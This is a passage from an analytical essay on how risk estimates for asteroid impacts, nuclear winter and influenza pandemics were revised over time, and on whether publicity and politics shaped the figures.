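Over 70 years this comes to about 1 in 29,000. Morrison and colleagues added the risk from tsunamis caused by somewhat smaller impacts in the ocean, and gave a total lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000. Worldwide, 1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years is an average of 3,000 a year, although in almost every year the number is zero.

The result depends heavily on the threshold, because smaller asteroids hit more often. Morrison and colleagues thought the true threshold could be ten times higher or lower in energy, which gave a lifetime risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000. A different threshold, rather than a disagreement about how often asteroids hit Earth, may also explain why the 1981 workshop's figure of 1 in 100,000 a year is five times theirs. Asteroids over 1 km hit about once in 100,000 years, so the workshop's figure is roughly what a threshold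 of 1 km would give.

Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of the world's population, then estimated how much energy such an impact would need. For a land impact of a million megatons, their formula for blast damage gives about 20 million deaths. Nearly all of the 1.5 billion deaths in their estimate would come from cold, crop failure and famine, which they had to infer from models of dust in the atmosphere because telescopes cannot test this part of the calculation.

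They put the chance that a large comet would cause human extinction far lower, at less than 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million per century. Toby Ord later gave the same per-century figure for existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets.

### What the surveys changed

When Morrison and colleagues wrote, astronomers had found fewer than 10% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km. The Spaceguard report proposed finding more than 90% within two decades with six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA did not build that network, but in 1998 it adopted the goal of finding 90% within ten years. Smaller telescopes with better detectors made most of the discoveries.

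The surveys hardly changed the estimated long-run rate of impacts. In *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* (2001), Chapman judged that the estimate had not changed significantly since a 1983 review by Shoemaker. The estimated number of large asteroids changed somewhat more. The table's figures up to 2004 come from Morrison and colleagues, Chapman's 2001 review and his later review, *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (2004). The 2011 figures come from NASA's WISE space telescope.

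| Date | Estimated asteroids over 1 km | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | About 1,500 | Under 10% |
| 2001 | 700 to 1,100 | Nearly half |
| 2004 | 1,100 ± 200 | About 55% |
| 2011 | About 980 | 93% |

By the mid-2020s, NASA estimated that more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids over one kilometre across had been found. Fewer than half of those over 140 metres, which are large enough to devastate a region, had been found.

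If astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit for the next century and find no collision, they can leave it out of the risk for that century. Only the undiscovered asteroids still count:

near-term rate = long-run rate × share not yet found

Suppose that large asteroids hit once in 500,000 years on average, and that astronomers have found and cleared 95% of them. The remaining rate is

(1 / 500,000) × 0.05 = 1 / 10,000,000

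or one impact in 10 million years. The chance of an impact in the next century falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. In his 2004 review, Chapman reached a similar figure, with a chance of probably less than 1 in 100,000 that an object 2 to 3 km wide would hit during the following century.

The formula slightly overstates the risk from asteroids, because the largest are the brightest and surveys tend to find them early. By 2004 astronomers believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid over 3 km. But the lower rate applies only to the period for which orbits have been calculated. Over the next million years, asteroids that pose no danger now will drift into new orbits, and the long-run rate will apply again.

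The formula also leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which may give only months of warning. The Spaceguard report estimated that its survey would cut the total risk by up to 75%, with much of the remainder coming from these comets. By 2003 a NASA team had lowered their share of the risk to about 1%. That share matters a great deal once astronomers have found most of the asteroids. Eliminating 95% of the asteroid risk would leave 29% of the original total if comets made up a quarter of it, but 6% if they made up 1%.

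Chapman's 2004 review shows how much of the fall came from each cause. The average of 3,000 deaths a year had already dropped to about 1,090, because astronomers now thought that there were fewer large asteroids and that it took a somewhat larger one to cause a global catastrophe. This was a better calculation of the same long-run average. Chapman expected the figure to drop to about 155 (range 36 to 813) once the survey had found 90% of the large asteroids. This second drop would be smaller in number of deaths, but it would be a reduction of 86%, compared with 64% for the first. It would come from ruling out impacts by individual asteroids, and would apply only to the near future.

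### The higher estimate for small impacts after Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500,000 tons of TNT. The explosion injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. Later that year, in *Nature*, Peter Brown and colleagues compared the explosion with about two decades of records from instruments that detect blasts in the atmosphere. They concluded that objects tens of metres wide might hit Earth up to ten times as often as estimated by other methods.

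A single explosion would be weak evidence for such a change, since an unlikely event can happen early, but the longer record of smaller blasts strengthened the case. The uncertainty in the old estimate was also about as large as the change. In 2004 Chapman described the rates for objects between about 10 and 200 metres as the least secure of all, with errors approaching a factor of ten, because they are too faint for telescopes to find easily and too rare for people to see many fall.

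So the estimated rate of small impacts rose during the same years that the estimated near-term risk from large ones fell. These revisions are compatible because they concern different objects and outcomes. An asteroid the size of the Chelyabinsk one can injure people in a city, but it cannot cool the climate or cause a global famine. Astronomers have found only a small fraction of the asteroids of that size, so they cannot yet reduce the estimated risk much by showing that individual asteroids will not hit Earth.

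### Why the probability for 2024 YR4 rose before it collapsed

The estimated chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth can change within days. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an object about 60 metres wide, in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell close to zero within a week. The asteroid was briefly rated 3 on the 0-to-10 hazard scale, according to UnHerd.

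A simplified example shows why the estimated chance of impact rose before it fell. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Suppose that the line is 1.3 million km long, that Earth, about 13,000 km wide, lies on it, and that every position is equally likely. The chance of a hit is then 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth no longer lies on it, the chance drops to zero.

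Neither the rise nor the fall was therefore a mistake. If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, about 97 in 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of impact will miss, and the estimated probabilities for the other three will keep rising to 100%. The climb from 1% to 3% was no basis for predicting a further rise, because astronomers had already used all the available observations to calculate the 3%.

In March 1998, astronomers raised a false alarm when they announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, which others took to mean more than 1 in 1,000. The announcement made headlines around the world, and a correction followed a day later. According to Chapman, the original calculation was wrong. By contrast, each estimate for 2024 YR4 was reasonable given the observations available at the time.

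In mid-2026 the Russian press was still quoting a chance of 0.0017%, or about 1 in 59,000, that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. Кошеленко (2026), in *Астроном Бурмистров рассказал о самом опасном для Земли астероиде 2024 YR4*, adds that astronomers plan to refine the orbit when the asteroid returns in 2028. In June 2025 NASA gave it a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. GameStar's *Kollision abgesagt* (2026) reported in August that a lunar collision had been ruled out. But *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026) still described one as possible in September, as did K-News' *Астероид, который пощадит Землю, может вместо этого столкнуться с Луной* (2026) in November.

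### Whether promotion of the hazard shaped the numbers

The people who publicised the asteroid hazard often had something to gain. Astronomers wanted telescopes, and weapons designers wanted work after the Cold War. In *Colliding Worlds*, a sociological study of science, Mellor (2007) argues that a small group of astronomers promoted the threat and repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme known as Star Wars. Mellor also argues that presenting the danger through stories of rescue by technology led the astronomers towards military solutions.

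There is good evidence that the weapons laboratories took an interest in asteroid defence. In January 1992 NASA held a workshop on the subject at Los Alamos, where Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, suggested developing a bomb a million times more powerful than any before it. At another meeting, at the Livermore laboratory, Russian weapons designers supported his call for large new nuclear weapons in orbit, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2013). Time's *Look Out* reported accusations that Star Wars scientists were using asteroids to revive their jobs.

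One estimate fits this explanation well. In the Livermore report *Cosmic Bombardment II*, Wood, Hyde and Ishikawa (1990) claimed that the main threat came from objects only 4 to 20 metres wide, which would cause about $60 million of damage a year on average. Objects that small give little warning, so a defence would need interceptors ready to launch, much like a defence against missiles. Morrison (2003), who attended the Los Alamos workshop, recalls that some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that a 4-metre asteroid was about the size of a missile.

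The estimate relied on an error in physics. Wood and colleagues reasoned that a 4-metre rock is heavy enough for its width to pass through the atmosphere without slowing much, but air pressure breaks up most rocks of that size at high altitude. Morrison and colleagues put the danger limit for stony objects at about 50 metres. The Chelyabinsk explosion showed that somewhat smaller objects can cause injuries, but the object involved was still far heavier than a 4-metre rock. Shoemaker and Morrison raised the objection at Los Alamos. Nobody in the audience questioned them, and most of the weapons scientists then gave talks that still assumed the danger came from 4-metre objects. But by later that spring, Teller had accepted that small objects were not the problem.

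The figures for large asteroids don't show the same influence, because people who disagreed strongly about what to do used much the same numbers. Wood and colleagues put the rate of impacts by 1 km asteroids at about one every 100,000 years, as the astronomers did, although a higher rate would have suited a weapons laboratory. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who warned in 1994 that technology for deflecting asteroids could be misused, also accepted a threshold of about 1.5 km for an impact that would kill more than a billion people.

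The timing also makes publicity a less likely cause. The asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, years after the main estimates, and the estimated death toll then fell. Chapman, who had campaigned for the survey, was among those who reported the lower figures. NASA did have an incentive to favour a low number, because its 90% goal would be easier to reach with 700 large asteroids than with 1,100. But the later count of about 980 was nearer the top of that range.

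Social choices had more influence on which figures people saw. The NASA team that reported in 2003 was assessing whether a new survey of smaller asteroids would be worth its cost, so it emphasised damage to property. Chapman points out that this gave tsunamis more weight than a count of deaths would have. Institutions also slowed publication. Organisers of a 1988 conference at first rejected Chapman and Morrison's paper, partly because they feared that a modern hazard would distract from the debate about the dinosaurs. *Science* later declined to send their longer article to reviewers. Neither decision seems to have changed the estimate.

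Mellor's argument is mainly about how astronomers presented the threat and which remedies they considered, so it doesn't depend on the impact rates being wrong. Publicity helped persuade Congress and NASA to support the search, which then showed that most of the large asteroids would miss, so publicity probably affected the risk estimate indirectly.

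## Nuclear winter from 1982 to 1991, the first predictions and their revision

Astronomers lowered the estimated risk of asteroid impacts by tracking asteroids, but no observation can show in advance what smoke from hundreds of burning cities would do to the climate. Scientists had to calculate the effect, and their answers changed when they changed their models or the amount of smoke they assumed.

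### The earlier concern about ozone

In the early 1970s scientists were debating whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Nuclear fireballs produce the same harmful gases, nitrogen oxides. According to Martin (1988), an Australian researcher who studied the politics of nuclear winter, scientists first examined the effect of bomb tests on ozone to show that the airliners were harmless. Others then pointed out that a full-scale war could be catastrophic for the ozone layer. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would destroy about half the ozone over much of the Earth for a year or more.

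Later estimates of ozone loss were lower, mainly because warheads had become smaller. MacCracken (1985), in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review of research at the Livermore weapons laboratory, explains that it takes an explosion of about half a megaton to lift nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 12 km up. By the early 1980s the superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with more numerous small ones. The 1975 estimate may therefore have been sound for the weapons of its time. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) still argued that nuclear war could cause human extinction, chiefly by destroying ozone, although Martin points out that most of the evidence for such a large loss had gone by then.

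### From explosions to cooling

In 1982 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. He and John Birks found no large loss of ozone in the journal's hypothetical war of about 5,750 megatons, but while working on the problem they began to consider smoke from fires. They estimated that a million square kilometres of forest might burn and release about 200 teragrams (Tg) of smoke, or 200 million tonnes, enough to absorb much of the sunlight. They did not calculate how much the surface would cool.

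*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) sets out the steps in a nuclear winter calculation. Explosions ignite buildings, forests and fuel stores, and the fires turn a small part of what they burn into smoke. Heat carries the smoke upwards, and rain washes some of it out. Winds spread the rest around the hemisphere, where it absorbs sunlight but lets most of the heat from the ground escape to space, so the surface cools.

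The height of the smoke strongly affects how long it lasts and how much it cools the surface. Rain usually clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but fine particles in the stratosphere can stay for more than a year. Smoke also cools the surface more if it lies above the greenhouse gases. Levi and Rothman (1985) illustrate this in *Nuclear winter*, a review for physicists, with a deliberately oversimplified model. In the model, a surface at 30 °C cools to −39 °C if a thick layer of smoke lies above those gases, but only to 9 °C if it lies below them.

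The soot injection, the mass of smoke particles that reaches the upper atmosphere, is a product of uncertain factors:

soot injection = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel burned × smoke per unit of fuel × share that stays aloft

In the best-known early study, the estimate of smoke from the outer parts of cities was the product of five assumed values: an area of 228,000 square kilometres, 30,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, half the fuel burning, 4.5% of the burned mass becoming fine smoke, and 75% of that smoke escaping the first rain. The result was about 115 Tg. If each true value were half the assumed one, the estimate would fall by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, to 3.6 Tg.

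Independent errors would usually cancel in part. If each of the five factors were equally likely to be double or half its true value, all five would err in the same direction only once in 16 cases. But the errors may not be independent, because an analyst looking for the worst case will tend to choose a high value each time.

Levi and Rothman gave each factor a plausible range, treated every value in the range as equally likely and calculated a total of 4 to 318 Tg of smoke. MacCracken expected mainly regional cooling below about 50 Tg and effects over much of both hemispheres above about 300 Tg. The plausible range therefore included both amounts too small to change the global climate and amounts large enough to cause a catastrophe.

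Cooling is so sensitive to the amount because smoke blocks light exponentially. If τ is the optical depth, a measure of how much absorbing smoke lies overhead, the share of direct sunlight that gets through when the Sun is overhead is

e^(−τ)

if scattering is left out. About 210 Tg spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere gives τ = 1.6, so 20% gets through. A tenth as much smoke lets through 85%.

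### The 1983 prediction

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, wrote the study that gave nuclear winter its name. They had already studied dust storms on Mars and volcanic eruptions. In *Nuclear Winter*, a Sunday magazine article, Sagan (1983) recalled that their calculations for volcanoes had agreed with the measured cooling. But that cooling was generally a fraction of a degree, and the new calculation predicted far greater cooling.

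The TTAPS baseline was a 5,000-megaton war that produced about 225 Tg of smoke. The one-dimensional model represented the whole hemisphere as a single column of air, with no winds, oceans or seasons, and spread the smoke evenly at once. Simulated land temperatures started at about 13 °C, fell by 30 to 40 °C within weeks and stayed below freezing for more than a month. *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) reported land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons. Smoke caused most of the cooling. With dust alone, the land cooled by an average of about 3 °C over the first year.

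The group knew that leaving out the oceans exaggerated the cooling. It estimated that the oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts, so a fall of 35 °C would become about 25 °C inland and 10 °C on the coast. Martin observes that most readers missed this correction because they looked at the abstract and tables, which gave the extreme figures for land.

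The paper's most quoted result was that a war of only 100 megatons might also bring freezing temperatures. This case had 2% of the baseline's explosive yield but 60% of its smoke. Levi and Rothman found that, for this case, the group had doubled the fuel in city centres, doubled the share of each city that counted as its centre and more than doubled the smoke released per tonne burned. Together, these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke from city-centre fires as the baseline assumptions would have. Despite its small yield, the attack would also have to burn the centres of about 1,000 cities, with a total population of more than 500 million.

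### How extinction entered the estimate

*Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983), published in the same issue of *Science*, considered how the cold and dark would affect living things. Its twenty authors, who included Sagan, warned of starvation, freezing and near-lethal radiation. They thought the human population might fall to prehistoric levels and wrote that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

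Martin found little support for the last step. The paper mentions human extinction only in its summary and conclusion and does not explain how the last survivors would die. It uses a 10,000-megaton war, twice the TTAPS baseline, and applies the land temperatures to the whole globe, although the oceans would cool much less. It notes that some countries depend on imported food but does not mention the grain that rich countries could save by eating less meat. Martin offered Tasmania as a counterexample, because it is a southern island with hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help its small population through a failed harvest.

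Ehrlich and colleagues concentrated on the worst cases because they thought governments should know what the most dangerous wars could do. That is a fair purpose for a warning, but their conclusion, "cannot be excluded", is compatible with a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

### How the temperatures came down

Three-dimensional models soon included the oceans, which earlier models had left out. In 1984 Curt Covey and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado found cooling of about 25 °C after a summer war, 10 °C after a spring war and only a few degrees after a winter one. MacCracken's two-dimensional model gave an average cooling of 8 °C over the hemisphere's land and about twice that in the middle latitudes beneath the smoke.

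Starting temperatures also mattered. A fall of 30 °C takes the land from the TTAPS average of 13 °C to −17 °C, but from a hot July day of 30 °C it takes the land only to freezing point. The Livermore researchers therefore found no sign of a long deep freeze, even where their model cooled as sharply as the original one. Later models, such as one described by Coupe (2019), again produced freezing summers.

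By 1985 the Livermore model could also simulate wind moving the smoke and rain washing it out. In a July simulation, the researchers injected 150 Tg of smoke at five places. Parts of Asia cooled by as much as 35 °C between the eleventh and twentieth days, while North America cooled far less because clean air blew in from the Pacific. With 15 Tg, the temperature hardly changed once the smoke had spread out, and a thin layer could warm the surface slightly.

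Other researchers questioned the amount of smoke. TTAPS had assumed 80 Tg from burning forests, partly by supposing that average forest cover surrounded every military target. Small and Bush examined likely targets, found that many were in fields or prairie, and estimated at most 2.2 Tg from all vegetation. Others thought this estimate somewhat too low, but even ten times as much smoke would be only about a quarter of the original figure. Livermore scientists also calculated that smoke particles would stick together in the first week and block up to 40% less light.

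One correction instead increased the amount of smoke expected to stay in the air. Robert Malone and colleagues used a model in which sunlight heats the smoke and makes it rise. In their July simulation, some of the smoke rose to between 15 and 25 km, above the rain, so ten times as much remained in the air after three weeks as in a simulation without this effect. In January, three times as much remained.

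The assessments of 1985 confirmed that a severe cooling was possible but gave no probability for it. The National Academy of Sciences took 180 Tg of smoke as its baseline, with a range of 20 to 650 Tg. An international scientific committee, SCOPE, concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it. The climate models had improved, but Penner (1986) showed in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* that published values for the factors determining their smoke input allowed anything from comparatively minor to massive effects on the climate.

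Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, brought the milder results to a wider public. Both had worked on the early three-dimensional models, and they now thought the likely effects would resemble autumn more than winter. They also questioned whether there was a sharp threshold for catastrophe. They did not regard this as a rejection of the basic theory, because much less cooling than TTAPS had predicted could still ruin crops.

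In 1990 the TTAPS group published a review that lowered its estimate. *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported the change in the *New York Times*. Using three-dimensional models, the group expected a full-scale war to cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, and by as much as 35 °C in some places.

| Estimate | Method | Cooling over land |
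|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | One column of air, no oceans | 30 to 40 °C |
| TTAPS, 1983, with its own ocean correction | Rough adjustment to a fall of 35 °C | About 25 °C inland, 10 °C on coasts |
| Covey and colleagues, 1984 | Three-dimensional, fixed smoke | About 25 °C in summer, a few degrees in winter |
| Livermore, 1985 | Three-dimensional, moving smoke, July | Up to 35 °C in parts of Asia, far less in North America |
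| TTAPS, 1990 | Review of three-dimensional models, midsummer | 10 to 20 °C on average, up to 35 °C locally |

The rows mix averages with local extremes, so the drop in estimated cooling from 35 °C to between 10 and 20 °C overstates how much the scientists changed their minds. The 1990 estimate is only moderately lower than the group's own ocean-corrected estimate from 1983. The larger change was to the prediction that a whole hemisphere would freeze for months.

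### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, before Iraqi troops had set most of the fires, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of southern Asia. The troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters put out the last of them in November. Temperatures beneath the smoke over the Persian Gulf fell by about 4 to 6 °C, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and the predicted damage in southern Asia did not occur. Sagan later acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* that his warning had been wrong.

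The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring. They reported that the fires produced less soot than expected, and that the smoke was less black, stayed lower and soon left the air. The forecast had therefore erred in the same direction at several steps, and because those steps were multiplied together, the errors compounded.

The fires were a much weaker test of nuclear winter. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, which would total 0.9 Tg over nine months. In the Livermore model, even 15 Tg had caused almost no lasting change. The nuclear winter models would therefore have predicted no global cooling from that much smoke, and none occurred in 1991. The smoke's failure to rise is more relevant, although scattered wells may not lift smoke as a burning city would.

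### Publicity and the choice of worst cases

The public heard about nuclear winter before the scientific papers appeared. *Parade*, which had a circulation of 30 million, published Sagan's article on 30 October 1983, and a conference opened in Washington the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. *Science* published the papers on 23 December. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of the campaign's promoters thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped it, because reporters who could not get near the fighting needed another story.

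The public saw the results before the full paper was published, which critics took as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory, quotes the physicist George Rathjens calling nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. But Sagan reported in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a closed meeting in April 1983, months before the public saw them, and that other groups had already made confirming calculations.

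Martin's stronger criticism is that most of the wars TTAPS described, from 100 megatons upwards, produced enough smoke or dust for a severe effect. Scenarios with widely varying amounts of smoke would have shown readers how much the effect depended on which targets burned. Levi and Rothman thought the baseline's area of urban fires very improbable, because both sides would probably need a deliberate policy of burning almost every enemy city.

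Martin, citing a letter from MacCracken, also says that a draft of the TTAPS paper used a 10,000-megaton war as its baseline. After comments from other scientists, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke's density and reduced the war to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted effects stayed the same.

The reduction did not exaggerate the danger, although it looks suspicious, because the corrected calculation would have given a worse result for the original war. The group may have wanted to keep its established result, which would be anchoring, or it may have preferred a war similar in size to the one in *Ambio*. A second-hand account written five years later is not enough to establish which.

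Sagan's political aims were clear. In his *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, then argued for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. The claim that this level was low and sharply defined supported his policy well, but it was one of the weaker scientific claims. At the Washington conference he declined to discuss policy, but then said that a country that destroyed another's missiles in a first strike would very probably have committed suicide.

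### Resistance from the other side

The opponents had interests as well. Edward Teller, who had helped create the Livermore laboratory, argued that the claims were exaggerated. He also believed that being able to fight a nuclear war was a way to prevent one. Livermore had studied dust from nuclear explosions in the 1960s, but nobody there had presented the subject as important for nuclear policy. Martin notes that Ehrlich had often made environmental warnings before, and that several critics, including the physicist S. Fred Singer, had disputed earlier warnings of this kind.

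Calculations at the Livermore weapons laboratory did not support Teller's view, even though its scientists had institutional reasons to dismiss nuclear winter. An internal Livermore study from 1983, described by Portside (2024), found that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30 °C and cut sunlight at the surface by 90% or more. Livermore scientists also presented results at a public seminar in Italy that summer. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a 1984 briefing in which the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma", and reports that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

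Officials objected more to the policy conclusions than to the physics. In a 1985 report to Congress, quoted by Scouras and colleagues, the Department of Defense said that possible climatic effects only strengthened the need to prevent war and the United States could not relax its standards for deterrence. That September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the federal civil defence agency admitted that it had not considered the long-range implications.

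Russell Seitz, a Harvard associate who favoured maintaining American military strength, accused the theory's supporters of passing off conjecture as fact. He quoted eminent physicists who had apparently ridiculed it. When Martin wrote to them, Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said the words attributed to him, Richard Feynman could not remember whether he had, and Jonathan Katz confirmed his quote. Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science "unreliable", not "terrible". TTAPS replied partly by attacking Seitz's credentials, and got some of the details wrong.

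The critics were right about many of the uncertainties, including rain, gaps in the smoke and clumping of particles, but they did not build their own models. Much of the dispute was about the burden of proof, because TTAPS and Ehrlich wanted to show that a disaster was possible, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely.

### Which revisions would have come anyway

The reduction in predicted cooling can be explained without politics. TTAPS had pointed out the effect of the oceans in its first paper, and any group with a three-dimensional model would have found it. The revisions for the seasons and for the smaller contribution from forests need no political explanation either, nor does the upward revision for smoke that rises in sunlight. The estimated loss of ozone also fell during the 1970s and early 1980s although, as Martin notes, scientists had run no large media campaign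 on it.

Publicity probably sped up the corrections by attracting money and critics to the subject. It also made the revision seem larger, because the public had heard about the coldest predictions and about extinction. The move away from talk of extinction was mostly a change of emphasis, since nobody had calculated a probability of extinction that later evidence could lower.

The amount of smoke was the question that most needed further work, but Scouras and colleagues found that research had almost stopped by the end of the Cold War in 1991 and did not revive until 2007. They attributed the loss of interest mainly to the end of the superpower confrontation, and partly to the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of resolving the uncertainties. For about fifteen years the estimate did not change, and the range for smoke, its most important input, remained wide.

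## Pandemic forecasts from 1976 to 2019

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but forecasters can draw on the few influenza pandemics of the past century. For a long time officials warned of the next pandemic without quantifying the risk. By 2017 insurers' modellers and economists were publishing annual probabilities for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

### The American swine flu programme of 1976

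In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most of the sick men had an ordinary strain, but laboratories found a different virus in several, one of whom had died. Specialists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic and had survived since the 1920s only in pigs. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the second virus, but investigators found no sign of it spreading outside the camp.

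Many specialists were already expecting a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, which suggested another in 1979. He based this cycle on only two intervals. A later UK government summary describes pandemics as rare and random, and lists those of the past hundred years as 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. That list leaves out 1946 and has gaps of 39, 11 and 41 years.

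On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) interviewed many of those present for *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next health secretary commissioned. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none stated a figure at the meeting. They gave these figures after the programme had failed, so hindsight may have lowered them.

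The uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, and the answer was "Unknown". Later that morning Mathews told the budget director that there would be a major epidemic and that it was projected to kill a million Americans. The 1918 pandemic had killed about half a million Americans, and the population had since doubled.

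Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. The advisers thought antibiotics would prevent a literal repeat of 1918, and few expected a very severe disease. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some of them may have applied their percentage to each question separately. In that case, their estimates of the chance of a pandemic as severe as 1918 ranged from 1 in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02) to 1 in 25 (0.2 × 0.2).

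Officials had reasons to avoid numbers. In *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg report that doctors thought it unprofessional to express a judgement in terms they could not call scientific, especially in front of laymen. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were proud of having refused to give a numerical estimate. Some of the scientists did estimate probabilities, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing an academic paper. Officials also expected more blame for failing to prevent deaths than for wasting vaccine.

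A number might not have changed the first decision. Mathews said afterwards that no politician could tell voters he had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%. But it would have given the government a reason to reconsider as the months passed. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic in March was 10%, and that a virus about to cause one had a 70% chance of producing another visible outbreak by July, while a harmless one had none. After a spring and early summer without an outbreak, the chance would be

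(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

Officials had described the probability only as "unknown", so they had no number to lower in this way. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, but the committee never answered.

President Ford instead committed the government to vaccinating the whole population. Vaccination began that autumn, and the government suspended it in December. Joseph Califano, the health secretary who commissioned the study, writes in his introduction to the published book that the vaccine had been linked with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. The pandemic never came. Someone with a private estimate of 2% to 20% should have expected that, but it contradicts what Mathews told the budget director.

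### Bird flu in 2005 and 2006

The next major alarm concerned H5N1, a bird flu spreading through poultry in Asia. It rarely infected people, but it killed many of those it did. On 29 September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a doctor at the World Health Organization (WHO), to coordinate its response. CIDRAP News (2005) reported that he thought the virus would very likely soon start spreading easily between people, and that a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million. A day later the WHO distanced itself from his upper figure and called 2 million to 7.4 million deaths a reasonable working forecast, according to RTÉ's *WHO revises Avian Flu forecasts*. The Independent noted that other scientists' forecasts ranged from under 2 million to 360 million.

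These figures all estimate how many people would die if a pandemic occurred, and much of the disagreement arises because forecasters had different past pandemics in mind. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) found six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, while the 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. The WHO's 2005 range equalled 0.03% to 0.11% of the population, close to the milder pandemics, while Nabarro's upper figure of 2.3% was closer to the 1918 toll. According to CIDRAP News' *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm thought the WHO's range was unrealistically low because ordinary influenza already killed about 1.8 million people every two years.

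There was little public discussion of how likely the pandemic was. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields at a meeting on pandemic influenza. They asked how likely it was that H5N1 would, within three years, become able to spread efficiently between people, through at least two rounds of infection. The medical experts' median answer was 15% and the other experts' was 60%, according to Carnegie Mellon's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006). The medical experts' median estimate of deaths worldwide if this happened was 20 million in the best case and 180 million in the worst.

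The two groups largely agreed on how bad a pandemic would be but disagreed on how likely it was. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baruch Fischhoff suggests that the non-medical experts saw how worried the specialists were and assumed the specialists thought a pandemic was likely. The specialists' worry made sense even at a 10% probability, because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of those infected. Fischhoff adds that the extensive news coverage never reported the specialists' probability, so the public had no better way to interpret their alarm than the non-medical experts did.

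H5N1 did not start spreading efficiently between people in those three years, which slightly favours the medical experts. An estimate of 15% implies an 85% chance of that outcome, and an estimate of 60% implies a 40% chance, so the outcome supports the lower estimate by a factor of only about two. Judging whether a group's probabilities are reliable takes many forecasts, and neither group had such a record for pandemics.

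### The mild pandemic of 2009

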